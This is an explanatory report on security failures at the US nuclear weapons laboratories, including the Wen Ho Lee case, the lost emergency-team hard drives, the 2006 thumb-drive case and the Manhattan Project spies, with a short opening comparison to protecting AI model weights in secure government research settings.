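# Security failures at the US nuclear weapons laboratories and what they suggest for AI alignment research

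## The weapons laboratories and what they have to protect

The United States designs and maintains its nuclear weapons at three national laboratories: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. The federal government owns all three. They have held some of the country's most dangerous technical secrets since the 1940s, and people have stolen, mislaid or carelessly exposed some of them. The bigger scandals led to inquiries and new rules, and scientists complained that the rules were damaging research. This history now interests people outside nuclear policy because some of them want to move advanced artificial intelligence (AI) research into similar secure government settings.

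### What the laboratories do

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees the weapons laboratories. According to its guide *Locations*, Los Alamos and Livermore are responsible for the nuclear explosives package, the part of a weapon that produces the nuclear blast. Sandia develops and tests the nonnuclear components and does the systems engineering for every US nuclear weapon.

The laboratories' work changed when the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Scientists now simulate weapons on large computers, draw on data from old underground tests, and check their simulations against experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes these methods in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026).

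So spies, who had wanted drawings and dimensions in 1945, might have wanted the codes by 1999. That year a panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), a body of outside advisers to the White House, ranked the laboratories' research with high-performance computers especially high among the targets of foreign espionage. The panel, led by former senator Warren Rudman, expected both friendly and hostile intelligence services to keep spying on the laboratories.

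All three laboratories do open research as well as secret weapons work, on the same site and sometimes with the same people. According to the University of California's *UC National Laboratories*, Los Alamos had a leading role in mapping the human genome. Livermore works on energy and climate as well as warheads. Howard Baker, a former senator, and Lee Hamilton, a former congressman, reviewed a security lapse at Los Alamos for the secretary of energy. Their report, *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000), noted that the laboratory's weapons design division also applied its expertise to nondefense technologies. Guarding the outer fence therefore does little to protect the secrets, because most of the decisions that matter are made inside it, when one employee shows another a file or takes a disk out of a vault.

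Congress gave NNSA $25.4 billion for fiscal year 2026. About $1.25 billion of that went to Defense Nuclear Security, the program that pays for guards and physical protection at all of NNSA's sites. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) lists another $688 million for information technology and cybersecurity.

### Who owns them and who runs them

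The government owns the site of each weapons laboratory and pays for the work, but a university or company runs the laboratory under contract and employs the staff. The physicists who design warheads are therefore not federal employees.

Each laboratory operates under a management and operating contract, in which a federal agency hires an outside organization to run a government facility devoted to the agency's major programs. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) describes a much closer relationship than an ordinary purchase. The contractor draws money directly from federal accounts, and the government reimburses its allowable costs instead of paying a fixed price. NNSA grades the contractor every year, and the grade can affect the fee and the length of the contract. Few organizations can do the work, so there is little competition for the contracts. In fiscal year 2022,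 NNSA had about 1,800 federal staff, while the contractors at its eight sites had about 59,000. That is more than thirty contractor employees for each federal one, so the government has to rely on the contractors to supervise daily work.

The University of California was the contractor at Los Alamos for most of the period. It agreed to manage the laboratory in 1943 and ran Livermore from its founding in 1952. Since 2006 the university has helped run Los Alamos as a member of two successive companies, currently Triad National Security. Separate companies now operate Livermore and Sandia.

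Above the contractor stood the Department of Energy (DOE), which Congress created in 1977, mainly in response to the energy crisis. DOE inherited the weapons program from the old Atomic Energy Commission by way of a short-lived successor, along with a scattering of regional offices. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy* (1999) sets out the chain of authority as it stood at the height of the scandals:

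- The secretary of energy and the deputy secretary sat at the top.
- Program offices in Washington, such as the one for defense programs, set strategy and policy.
- Regional operations offices supervised the contracts and carried out the programs.
- The contractors ran the sites from day to day.

Los Alamos and Livermore had nearly the same duties but reported to Washington through different channels. The Albuquerque office, which supervised Los Alamos, answered to the defense programs office, while the Oakland office, which supervised Livermore, answered to the office of science. The university also had an oversight role, which its Board of Regents delegated to the university's president, who appointed the laboratory directors with DOE's agreement.

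Line management is the chain of managers who direct the work, as distinct from the separate offices that write security policy or inspect for compliance. Baker and Hamilton counted at least five major offices at DOE headquarters with a part in security at Los Alamos, in addition to NNSA's own security and counterintelligence offices, DOE's program offices, several layers of staff in New Mexico, the university, and the laboratory's management. *Science and Security in the 21st Century*, a commission's 2002 report to the secretary of energy, argued that line management must be responsible for security, as it is for safety.

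NNSA came out of this argument. Rudman's panel had proposed either a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE or a wholly independent one, and Congress chose the semi-autonomous agency. President Clinton signed the law in October 1999 while objecting to parts of it, and NNSA began work in 2000. It has kept the basic arrangement of Washington headquarters, field offices and contractors. Headquarters now directs the programs, and the field offices, mostly beside the laboratories, oversee the contractors' performance, including their security.

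### Secrets, and who may see them

Classified information is information the government has formally decided to protect because its release would damage national security. It has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in increasing order of the harm officials expect from disclosure.

Weapons science has its own legal category, called Restricted Data. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material in them, and the use of that material to generate energy, except for whatever the government has released. Most government secrets begin when an official decides to classify something, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, so a physicist can create a secret by solving a problem on a whiteboard. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

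A security clearance is the government's judgment, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. DOE's main clearance for weapons work is the Q clearance. Even with a clearance, a person may see only what the job requires, a rule called need to know, and someone with access to the material must decide whether a cleared colleague's request meets that test. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* traces this approach to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Its managers pioneered or refined compartmentalization, the practice of dividing secret work into parts so that few people know the whole.

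Compartments limit how much one careless or disloyal person can give away, but they do little to protect material that the person needs for the job. The danger that someone with authorized access will steal, leak or sabotage is called the insider threat, and DOE was already describing it as serious in 1984. In October 1988 a DOE official said at a meeting that the department had done essentially all it could against outsiders. On the same day, GAO published a report on major weaknesses in the weapons laboratories' controls on foreign visitors, who have badges and hosts and so are not clearly outsiders or insiders.

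Officials usually classify each document separately, according to its contents. This can also miss the added risk of storing many documents together, a problem that computers made much worse. Baker and Hamilton accepted that each file on a pair of lost hard drives was correctly classified as Secret, but argued that putting so much weapons data in one small object created a much greater risk. They wanted such collections encrypted and classified by their total value to a thief.

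### Why research and secrecy conflict

Research improves when many people can criticize it. A theorist who has made a mistake usually depends on somebody else to notice it, and that person may work in another division, laboratory or country. Need-to-know rules reduce the number of people who can look, and select them by job description rather than by how likely they are to spot the error. Baker and Hamilton contrast good science, which needs open access and freewheeling debate, with good information security, which needs small compartments and limited access.

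The dispute over secrecy in nuclear research began before the Manhattan Project, when the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi argued over whether to publish research on nuclear chain reactions. During the war, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, clashed over secrecy with General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project.

Two reviews disagreed about how well the laboratories had handled the conflict. Rudman's panel called DOE's record on secrecy the worst its members had ever encountered. Fifteen months later Baker and Hamilton, who had access to the panel's archives, wrote that managers and scientists had on the whole handled the tension well for decades, with some dramatic exceptions. They differed partly because the panel looked at how long known flaws had gone uncorrected, a measure on which DOE did terribly, while Baker and Hamilton gave more weight to decades of successful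 weapons work that had stayed protected. Neither could count undetected losses, so any overall grade for the laboratories involves some guesswork.

Both reviews rejected the idea that the country must choose between science and security. Rudman's panel pointed to NASA and to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as bodies that had advanced technology with a respectable security record, and described the contrast with DOE as a controlled experiment "of a sort". The comparison is loose, because neither agency designs nuclear warheads and DARPA mostly pays other organizations to do its research.

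### Security culture

Security culture means the shared attitudes and habits that determine whether staff follow, ignore or improve security rules in daily work. A laboratory can have plenty of rules and still have a poor security culture. Baker and Hamilton found DOE's written policies generally rigorous and thorough, but worried that there were so many that they were confusing. One rule required staff to report missing secret material within eight hours. In the case they reviewed, managers learned of the missing material after more than three weeks, and some employees thought this complied with the rule.

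Rudman's panel went further and predicted that the attitudes and behavior of the people running the laboratories would protect secrets better than any law, regulation or organization chart. Manhattan Project officials had held a similar view. According to the project's official history, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, the reasons for keeping quiet were largely patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. Workers with those motives still leaked information. The project's security staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorized people, most of them apparently accidental.

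An inquiry held after a lapse can always blame the culture and cite the lapse itself as proof. Culture is a more useful explanation when it refers to behavior that someone could have observed beforehand, such as whether people signed disks out of the vault or reported small mistakes without waiting for somebody to find them.

### Main lapses and reports since 1945

The rows from 1979 to 1997 follow the chronology in the appendix to *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

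| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1945 | Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gives bomb design information to a Soviet courier |
| 1950 | Fuchs confesses in Britain |
| 1979 | GAO reports that DOE declassified a weapon design document by mistake |
| 1986 | Representative John Dingell writes to President Reagan about security weaknesses at the laboratories |
| 1988 | GAO reports major weaknesses in controls on foreign visitors |
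| 1991 | GAO reports that Livermore cannot adequately account for its secret documents |
| 1994 | DOE staff report that no single headquarters office is responsible for security |
| 1995 | Government analysts conclude that China has obtained classified US nuclear information |
| 1997 | The FBI reports to Congress and DOE on the department's counterintelligence program |
| 1998 | President Clinton orders counterintelligence reforms at DOE |
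| June 1999 | Rudman's panel publishes its report |
| October 1999 | President Clinton signs the law creating NNSA |
| December 1999 | A grand jury indicts the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee over copied weapons files |
| May–June 2000 | Two hard drives with weapons data go missing at Los Alamos and turn up behind a copier |
| September 2000 | Baker and Hamilton report on the hard drives |
| 2002 | A commission publishes *Science and Security in the 21st Century* |
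| 2004 | Los Alamos halts work after reporting classified disks missing |
| 2006 | Police find classified Los Alamos documents in a private home |
| 2012 | Three protesters break into the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee |
| 2014 | A congressional advisory panel reports on the governance of NNSA |
| 2020 | A judge sentences a former Los Alamos scientist for lying about a Chinese recruitment program |
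| 2020 | NNSA finds that hackers have reached its networks through SolarWinds software |
| February 2025 | GAO reports that NNSA lacks goals and data for judging its latest management reforms |
| July 2025 | Hackers reach NNSA systems through a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint |

### The comparison with AI

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. A national-lab-like setting is a government-owned or government-supervised site with clearances, need-to-know rules and restricted publication. People compare AI companies to Los Alamos because both hold something that foreign governments want, in a form that an insider can copy. AI companies' researchers also rely on criticism from outsiders, many of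 whom would not have clearances.

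## How secret data was lost or copied at Los Alamos

In three losses at Los Alamos between 1993 and 2006, the secrets were on tapes, disks or drives small enough to fit in a pocket. Wen Ho Lee, a scientist in the weapons design division, copied bomb-simulation codes onto ten tapes, and seven of them went missing. Two hard drives belonging to an emergency team disappeared from a vault and were later found behind a photocopier. A subcontractor's employee took home a thumb drive and a pile of printed documents. Investigators never proved that a foreign government received any of this material, but they also never established where the tapes and hard drives had been.

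### The search for the W-88 leak

The FBI came to Lee while investigating a different matter, the suspected leak of a warhead design to China. In 1995 someone handed the US government a Chinese document with classified details of several American warheads, including the W-88, the compact warhead on the Trident II submarine missile. Government scientists had already noticed that China's weapons were improving quickly. DOE opened an inquiry, which concluded in May 1996 that Lee appeared to have had the "opportunity, means and motivation" to give the W-88 design away. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh later defended the government's handling of the case before Congress. But in *Statement for the Record* (Reno and Freeh, 2000), they also admitted that the FBI should have tested DOE's conclusion and ruled out other suspects before relying on it.

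The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) separates two facts that DOE's inquiry had linked: China's weapons had advanced quickly, and China had obtained classified American design information. Hardly anyone disputed either fact, but people disagreed about whether the stolen information explained the advance. If it did, the FBI should look for one person who had handed over most of a warhead design from one place. Otherwise, China could have collected pieces from many people in many offices, and the FBI needed to search much more widely. The FBI kept to the narrow search until 1999.

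That choice looks bad in hindsight. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that investigators had found the same mistake in the Chinese document and in an early-1980s Navy document about the W-88. Los Alamos had several dozen copies, and others had gone to the Pentagon, DOE and probably the company that assembled the W-88. The investigation had shifted towards the Pentagon and its contractors by late 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage.

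The FBI had reasons to suspect Lee. In 1982 it wiretapped a call in which he offered to help a former Livermore employee, whom it suspected of passing secrets to China, by finding out who had informed on him. Lee denied making the call until agents confronted him with proof. DOE's security office recommended taking away his access to secrets, but he kept it, and the FBI closed the case in 1984. Ten years later a senior Chinese weapons scientist visiting Los Alamos greeted Lee as someone who had helped China's program, and the FBI heard that the help had involved computer codes. It opened a second case, then shelved it in November 1995 to wait for the W-88 inquiry. The focus therefore shifted from codes to a warhead design, and nobody looked at Lee's computer.

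### How Lee copied the codes

The Los Alamos network had four partitions, including an open one for unclassified work, whose users needed no clearance, and a secure one, where people with Q clearances could do both secret and unclassified work. Scientists often moved unclassified problems to the secure partition, which had more computing power, and moved the results back afterwards. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Indictment*, users had to verify that a file was unclassified and mark it so before moving it to the open partition, so the safeguard against taking secrets out was the user's own judgment.

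Lee used this route in 1993 and 1994. Reno and Freeh describe what he did:

1. He collected secret files on the secure partition and packed them into large archives.
2. He saved each archive with a typed command that marked it as unclassified.
3. He used a computer intended for moving unclassified work out of the secure partition to transfer the archives to the open one.
4. He stored them in his own directory there, where anyone on the internet with his user number and password could have reached them.
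5. He went to another division, where a colleague had a computer with a tape drive, and copied the archives onto cartridges.

Copying the files took Lee nearly 40 hours over 70 days. He created nineteen archives and put seventeen of them on nine tapes. With a later tenth tape, the total came to more than 800 megabytes, or about 400,000 pages. He could not have done this by accident, because he had to override the computers' default settings, but that doesn't mean he intended to give the files to anyone.

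Lee had to leave his own division to copy the files to tape because its scientists had no tape drives in those years and could make a tape only with help from one of the division's computer specialists. By 1997 the laboratory let them attach drives directly to secure machines. Lee made the tenth tape that year, which contained newer codes and test data, and he did not need the open network or anyone else's computer to do it.

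### Missed chances to stop him

Los Alamos had a monitoring program that compared each scientist's computer use with that person's normal pattern, and in 1993 it flagged Lee's transfers. The Senate Judiciary Committee found that a DOE official who knew about the alert did not act on it or tell the department's counterintelligence staff or the FBI. DOE replied that the program was new, that many scientists were moving data at the time because of a change in the computer system, and that an average of 180 users a week exceeded the program's limits.

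At 180 a week, there were more than 9,000 alerts a year, too many for any security office to investigate each one as possible espionage. The committee suggested comparing the alerts with the names of people already under investigation. That would have taken little work, but it would not have worked in 1993, when the FBI had no open case on Lee. It could have worked in 1994, when he was still copying files and the FBI was investigating him. The monitoring records for that year are missing.

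The government missed later chances too. In 1997 the Justice Department rejected the FBI's request for electronic surveillance of Lee. He also kept his access to weapons secrets for two and a half years after DOE's inquiry named him. *Chapter Eighteen* of the Justice Department's internal review, led by the federal prosecutor Randy Bellows, found that the FBI had first asked for Lee to keep his access without seriously considering alternatives. When FBI Director Freeh dropped the bureau's objection to removing him in August 1997, DOE still let him keep his access, partly out of bureaucratic inertia. Lee made the tenth tape while he was the main suspect in an espionage investigation.

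DOE finally acted in December 1998, when a House committee investigating Chinese espionage seemed likely to expose the department's mistakes. On December 23 contract examiners gave Lee a polygraph test and reported that he had passed, a result that FBI experts later rejected. During the session he admitted to unreported contacts with Chinese scientists, so managers suspended his access that afternoon. Nobody was watching him when he began trying to get back into the secure area at 9:36 that evening, or when he tried again at 3:31 the next morning. In January the laboratory's computer help desk, which did not know about the suspension, reactivated his account. He asked the help desk how to get rid of the backup copies of deleted files, and by February 10 he had deleted more than 360 files.

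Investigators learned of the copying in March 1999, about six years after it began. They searched Lee's office and found a one-page list of files from his open directory. A physicist from his division recognized descriptions of secret weapons data on the list. Computer staff then recovered the deleted files from an archive. In April, agents searched his home and found a notebook with an index of the tapes. Lee has said the missing tapes were still in his office on the day of the December polygraph.

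### Fifty-nine counts and one guilty plea

Los Alamos fired Lee on March 8, 1999. A grand jury indicted him on December 10 on 59 counts, all concerning the nineteen archives and ten tapes.

| Counts | Charge | Basis of each count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | Tampering with or concealing Restricted Data | One archive |
| 20–29 | Removing Restricted Data | One tape |
| 30–39 | Acquiring Restricted Data | One tape |
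| 40–49 | Unlawfully gathering national defense information | One tape |
| 50–59 | Unlawfully retaining national defense information | One tape |

The first 39 counts came under the Atomic Energy Act, carried a possible life sentence, and required prosecutors to prove that Lee intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Intent was the weak part of the case. Reno and Freeh acknowledged that the FBI had found no direct evidence that Lee passed secrets to a foreign government. Their circumstantial evidence was that he had worked secretly, destroyed evidence and looked for jobs abroad, and that his colleagues could think of no work-related reason for the tapes. Lee said he made them in case the laboratory's computers failed. Other scientists doubted this, because there were simpler, authorized ways to back up files.

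The judge, James Parker, at first agreed to hold Lee without bail. Lee spent months in solitary confinement, apart from meetings with his lawyers and an hour a week with his family. The FBI's lead agent then admitted misstating what a colleague had said about Lee's reason for borrowing the computer, and overstating the evidence that Lee had sent letters looking for work. Parker also ruled in Lee's favor in a dispute over secret evidence, and the government feared that a trial would force it to reveal weapons data. In August 2000 Parker ruled that the government's evidence was no longer clear enough to keep Lee in jail, but an appeals court put the release on hold.

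On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to Count 57, a felony charge of keeping Tape L, which held one archive of simulation code. *Transcript of Proceedings* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, 2000) records a sentence of the 278 days he had already served and a $100 fee. The prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts. Lee agreed to answer questions under oath for ten days and to say what had happened to the tapes.

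Parker then apologized to Lee "for the unfair manner you were held in custody". Parker had ordered the months of harsh confinement before trial after receiving information from the government that now seemed misleading. He could not see why officials who had called Lee an extreme danger were now willing to let him go almost without conditions. But he also told Lee that he had committed a serious crime, had faced some risk of conviction at trial, and had not received an unjust sentence.

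Reno and Freeh answered that they had needed Lee's cooperation to find the tapes. They told Congress that Lee had revealed just before the plea that he had made copies, so fourteen or more tapes might be missing. Lee told investigators that he had thrown the tapes into a trash bin at the laboratory. FBI agents dug through the county landfill and recovered more than ten tapes, but none were his, according to NNBW's *The mystery deepens; the tapes aren't found*. Officials conceded that they had no physical evidence contradicting his story.

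Lee was born in Taiwan, and his supporters said the government had singled him out because of his ethnicity, as FAS's *April 2000 News* (2000) notes. Reno and Freeh denied this, and the Senate committee found no evidence for it. Parker had ordered the government to produce documents that might have helped settle the question, but the plea agreement ended the case before the government had to hand them over.

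### The emergency team's hard drives

While Lee was in jail, Los Alamos lost two hard drives from the same division. They belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, a group of specialists from several laboratories who would fly out to find and disable a terrorist's nuclear device. Each drive was about the size of a deck of cards and fitted into a laptop that team members carried on exercises and missions. The data on them could have helped a hostile country or group design a weapon. The team had to carry all of the data because nobody could predict what kind of device the team would face.

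The drives belonged in a vault, which the team shared with another laboratory program because space was short. Anyone who took them out had to account for them. On May 7, 2000, team members noticed that the drives were gone. A wildfire forced the laboratory to evacuate the next day (Orr, 2000, *Disk drives found, but Los Alamos questions linger*). Staff then checked whether a sister laboratory had the drives for an exercise, and ruled this out on May 30. Security officials confirmed the loss on May 31, and the laboratory's director learned of it on June 1.

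The employees who thought this met the eight-hour rule told Baker and Hamilton that the eight hours had not begun until May 30, because until then the drives might simply have been somewhere else. Laboratory managers rejected this reading, and DOE's manual contradicts it by requiring an immediate report of any potential compromise. Still, it is easy to see why people who expected an innocent explanation, and who feared prosecution after what had happened to Lee, would check one more place first.

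On June 16 investigators found both drives behind a photocopier, inside the division's secure area but outside the vault. The Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier* reported that searchers had looked there several times before, which led Richard Shelby, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, to suggest that somebody had put them back. Baker and Hamilton could not tell whether the drives had been there all along. They thought the drives had quite possibly been missing since January, in which case nobody had noticed for four months. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson told senators that there was no evidence of espionage.

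Baker and Hamilton found that nearly everyone involved thought the team's security was somebody else's job:

- Some DOE officials who oversaw the team believed that the laboratory's managers were responsible.
- The laboratory's managers thought that DOE was responsible, especially after Richardson appointed a "security czar" in Washington.
- The laboratory's security staff considered the team special and exempt from their normal oversight.
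- The University of California had accepted responsibility in its contract, but a former chair of its advisory committee on the laboratories had no idea of this.

The acting head of defense programs at NNSA said the job belonged to that office. But the people nearest to the vault did not know this, and team members complained of inconsistent instructions from several places. DOE's inspectors had also missed the weaknesses beforehand. Baker and Hamilton concluded that nobody should have been surprised if someone had merely misplaced the drives.

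### The thumb drive of 2006

In July 2004 Los Alamos shut down most of its work after reporting classified disks missing, and then tightened its control of registered disks. The next loss involved an unregistered thumb drive. On October 17, 2006, police answering a call at a mobile home in Los Alamos found the drive and classified documents from the laboratory, along with evidence of drug use. A young woman who lived there had worked for a subcontractor, scanning old paper records into a computer archive. The job gave her access to many secret documents, though she had no part in designing weapons.

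She had copied files from a classified computer and printed others. Her lawyer said she had taken them home to catch up on work. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor in 2007, and prosecutors did not accuse her of giving the material to anyone. The laboratory learned of the loss only because the police visited her home for another reason.

In November 2006, DOE's inspector general reported that the laboratory had left ports open on classified computers, so a user could plug in a device and copy files. Some people also had access to classified equipment they were not entitled to use. The laboratory had written or applied its security policies inconsistently in several areas and had no policy in others.

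The year before, an inspector general's audit of 305 departing Los Alamos employees had found that 40 percent had not completed the laboratory's exit procedures, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). The laboratory could not be sure that these people had handed in their badges and accounted for their classified documents. Even a complete exit check might have missed the archivist's papers, because such a check compares what an employee returns with a list of what the employee received, and a private printout or personal thumb drive would not be on that list.

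### Why a collection is more dangerous than its parts

Stealing 400,000 pages from Los Alamos in 1945 would have required a truck. Tapes and drives later made that much data easy to carry, but a drive full of Secret files was still classified no higher than a single Secret memo. This worried Baker and Hamilton, and Lee's tapes help to explain why.

Prosecutors described three main kinds of file on the tapes. Source codes are programs that each simulate part of a nuclear explosion. Input decks give the exact dimensions and materials of particular weapons, and data files describe how those materials behave at different temperatures and densities. A foreign designer with all three could simulate American weapons and variations on them, but would still have much to work out with only one. One of the codes had a version that ran on ordinary workstations.

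The highest official label on any of the nineteen archives was Secret, one level below Top Secret, for information whose release could cause "serious damage". Yet Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons program at Los Alamos, testified for the prosecution at a bail hearing that the codes and data together could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands. Lee's experts said that much of the material was already public, though they had not examined the tapes. Even if Younger exaggerated a good deal, the archives together were probably worth far more than their individual labels suggested.

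Most of the data had never been through a classification review. It was labeled PARD, short for "protect as restricted data", which is a handling rule rather than a level of secrecy. The Associated Press' *Evidence suggests material downloaded by Lee was not classified* (2000) traced the label to the early decades of weapons computing, when the machines produced so many printouts that scientists could not lock them all in safes. Over time the laboratory extended the label to electronic files. DOE's guidelines said to treat PARD files as if they were classified, but Los Alamos gave them weaker computer protection than other weapons data.

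This led to a dispute over whether Lee had taken secrets at all. The Congressional Research Service describes the information as "not classified at the time". A DOE computer security official told the Associated Press that everything on the classified network counted as secret until a reviewer decided otherwise. The official's reading fits the rules better, and Lee admitted in court that he had copied national defense information. But the laboratory had given its largest collections of data a convenient label because they were too large to review, even though their size made them especially valuable to a thief. In 2001 the government created Sigma 16, a new category for nuclear weapons data, apparently in response to the case (Pincus, 2001, *Nuclear Arms Data Get New Classification*).

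Lee's Q clearance already covered Top Secret material, so a higher classification for the files would have helped only if it had brought stricter handling, such as fewer users or a second person's approval for each copy.

### What each fix would have caught

The data on the missing hard drives was not encrypted, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report*. Richardson ordered that classified drives be encrypted and that the vaults be guarded or alarmed at all times. Baker and Hamilton proposed a longer list of measures, including sign-out logs, bar codes and two-person rules, which require a second authorized person to be present. They also suggested sending data to the emergency team over secure links so that the team would not need to carry drives. The table compares these measures with the three losses. It also includes blocking computer ports, a measure added because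 of the 2006 case.

| Measure | Lee's tapes | Emergency team's drives | 2006 thumb drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Little help, since Lee could open the files | Drives of little use to a thief without the key | Little help, since the archivist worked with readable files |
| Sign-out log | No help | Names the last user and the date | No help |
| Bar codes and regular counts | No help, since Lee made the tapes himself | Loss noticed sooner, perhaps in January | No help with an unregistered device |
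| Two-person rule | Could have stopped the transfers and the copying | Could have stopped one person from removing the drives alone | Could have stopped the copying and printing |
| Fewer media, blocked ports | Could have stopped the tenth tape | Secure links might have replaced the drives | Could have stopped the thumb drive but not the printouts |

Logs and bar codes can track only objects that the laboratory has on record, such as the hard drives, which were official equipment kept in a vault. Lee and the archivist both made new copies that had never been in any inventory, so a laboratory could account for every registered disk and still lose data this way.

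Encryption protects data from someone who has the storage device but not the key, such as a burglar or a person who finds a drive behind a photocopier. It offers little protection against authorized users, who must be able to read the files to work and can usually copy them in readable form. With encryption, the hard-drive affair would probably have been an embarrassing search rather than a national scandal, but the other two cases would have changed little.

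The two-person rule might have helped in all three cases, but it takes a lot of time, and its success depends on which steps managers apply it to. X Division already had something like it in 1993, when scientists needed a computer specialist's help to make a tape. Lee avoided the specialists by moving the files to the open network, which he could do alone, and using a tape drive in another division. To prevent this, the rule would have had to require a second person's approval for moving files as well as making tapes. And if 180 people a week were triggering alerts, the second person might soon have been approving transfers without looking at them.

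Blocking ports and using fewer portable devices might also have helped in all three cases, and these measures require less vigilance. Going without such devices is hardest for groups like the emergency team, whose members might have to work somewhere with no secure link. But Los Alamos allowed tape drives on secure machines for a time, and nine years later it still had open ports on classified computers.

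Controls on disks and drives are less useful when an employee shares a secret with the wrong colleague. On August 28, 2025, DOE and NNSA settled with Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies, the contractor that runs the Kansas City National Security Complex, a Missouri plant that makes nonnuclear parts for weapons. The Department of Energy's *Settlement Agreement, Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies, LLC* (2025) concerns classified information that reached people who lacked the proper authorization or a need to know.

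## Spies, foreign visitors, intruders and hackers

The people who lost or copied data at Los Alamos already worked there. Outsiders have reached the weapons complex mainly through spies on the staff, visits and conversations, break-ins, and computer networks. The largest estimated damage came from the spies of the 1940s, who probably saved the Soviet Union two or three years in building its first bomb. Three protesters who broke into a uranium plant in 2012 took nothing but badly embarrassed the government. Investigators have often shown that outsiders got in through visits or hacking, but they have had much more trouble showing what was lost.

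### Fuchs and Hall

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist who fled to Britain to escape the Nazis. He began spying while working on British nuclear research and continued after he joined the Manhattan Project. Theodore Hall, the project's youngest physicist, approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944, when he was nineteen, and offered his services. Fuchs later accepted some money, but both men spied mainly out of political conviction. Hall said the Soviet Union had to keep up with work on the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference.

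The most valuable secret Fuchs and Hall gave the Soviets was the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. A simpler type of bomb fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, but the United States and its allies had tried to corner the world's best uranium ore. With the poor ore they had, the Soviets could make plutonium more cheaply than they could enrich uranium, so the stolen design helped them get around the shortage of good ore. Getting the design from two separate spies also reassured them that it was not an FBI trick. Fuchs and Hall also passed on methods of enriching uranium. In all, Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material.

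The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb on August 29, 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway wrote that the Soviets could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), was less sure that spying saved time at all, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, but he agreed that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. Checking a finished design is usually quicker than inventing one, so Holloway's estimate, which implies that spying saved two or three years, seems the better guess.

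Even a short head start may have mattered. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South, but in 1950 he agreed. The historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev think he changed his mind partly because he expected the Soviet bomb to keep the Americans out of the war.

The US government also published some of the information itself. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it released the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had worked. Soviet engineers used it as a general guide and a checklist of problems to solve, and the spies' material filled in some of what it left out.

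Fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees spied for the Soviet Union. The FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, were both responsible for catching them. General Groves worried less about disloyal scientists than about careless talk and Congress discovering what the project cost. He also could not be choosy about hiring, since many of the best physicists sympathized with the Soviet Union, then an ally.

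Codebreakers identified Fuchs from Soviet cables in 1949, when he was back in Britain and years after he had given the Soviets the bomb design. They identified Hall too, but he did not confess. The government could not use the cables against him in court without revealing that it could read them, so it did not prosecute him.

### Visitors and innocent conversations

A foreign intelligence service can also learn from scientists who don't know they are helping it. It does this through elicitation, which means drawing out information in a conversation that seems innocent, such as a chat about a technical problem over lunch. Rudman's panel at the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought that Chinese intelligence was very good at this and that DOE's staff were poorly prepared for it.

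The laboratories were receiving more and more foreign visitors, according to figures in *Management and Planning*, a chapter of the panel's 1999 report. DOE calls a country "sensitive" if it considers that country a hostile intelligence threat.

| Period | Foreign visitors a year | From sensitive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | 3,800 | 500 |
| Mid-1990s | 5,900 | More than 1,600 |
| 1998 | 7,600 | About 2,600 |

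The first two rows come from GAO and the last from DOE, so the counts may not be fully comparable.

DOE loosened its checks as the number of foreign visitors rose. In 1988 every visitor from a Communist country needed a records check. In 1994 DOE headquarters partly exempted Los Alamos and Sandia from background checks to save money and reduce a backlog. By 1996 DOE required a records check only for people from sensitive countries who would enter secure areas or discuss sensitive subjects, and its own task force found its definitions of those subjects too vague to be useful. The FBI and GAO later found that suspected foreign intelligence agents had entered the laboratories before officials knew anything about their backgrounds.

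GAO had warned DOE about foreign visitors in a 1988 audit. It looked at 637 visitors from sensitive countries and found that about a tenth had ties to foreign organizations suspected of nuclear weapons work. DOE had not asked for background information on them. Four years later DOE set up a visitor database, but it did not link the laboratories. They often failed to enter names and wrote their own programs instead, so a counterintelligence officer at one laboratory could not easily find out whether a suspicious applicant had already visited another.

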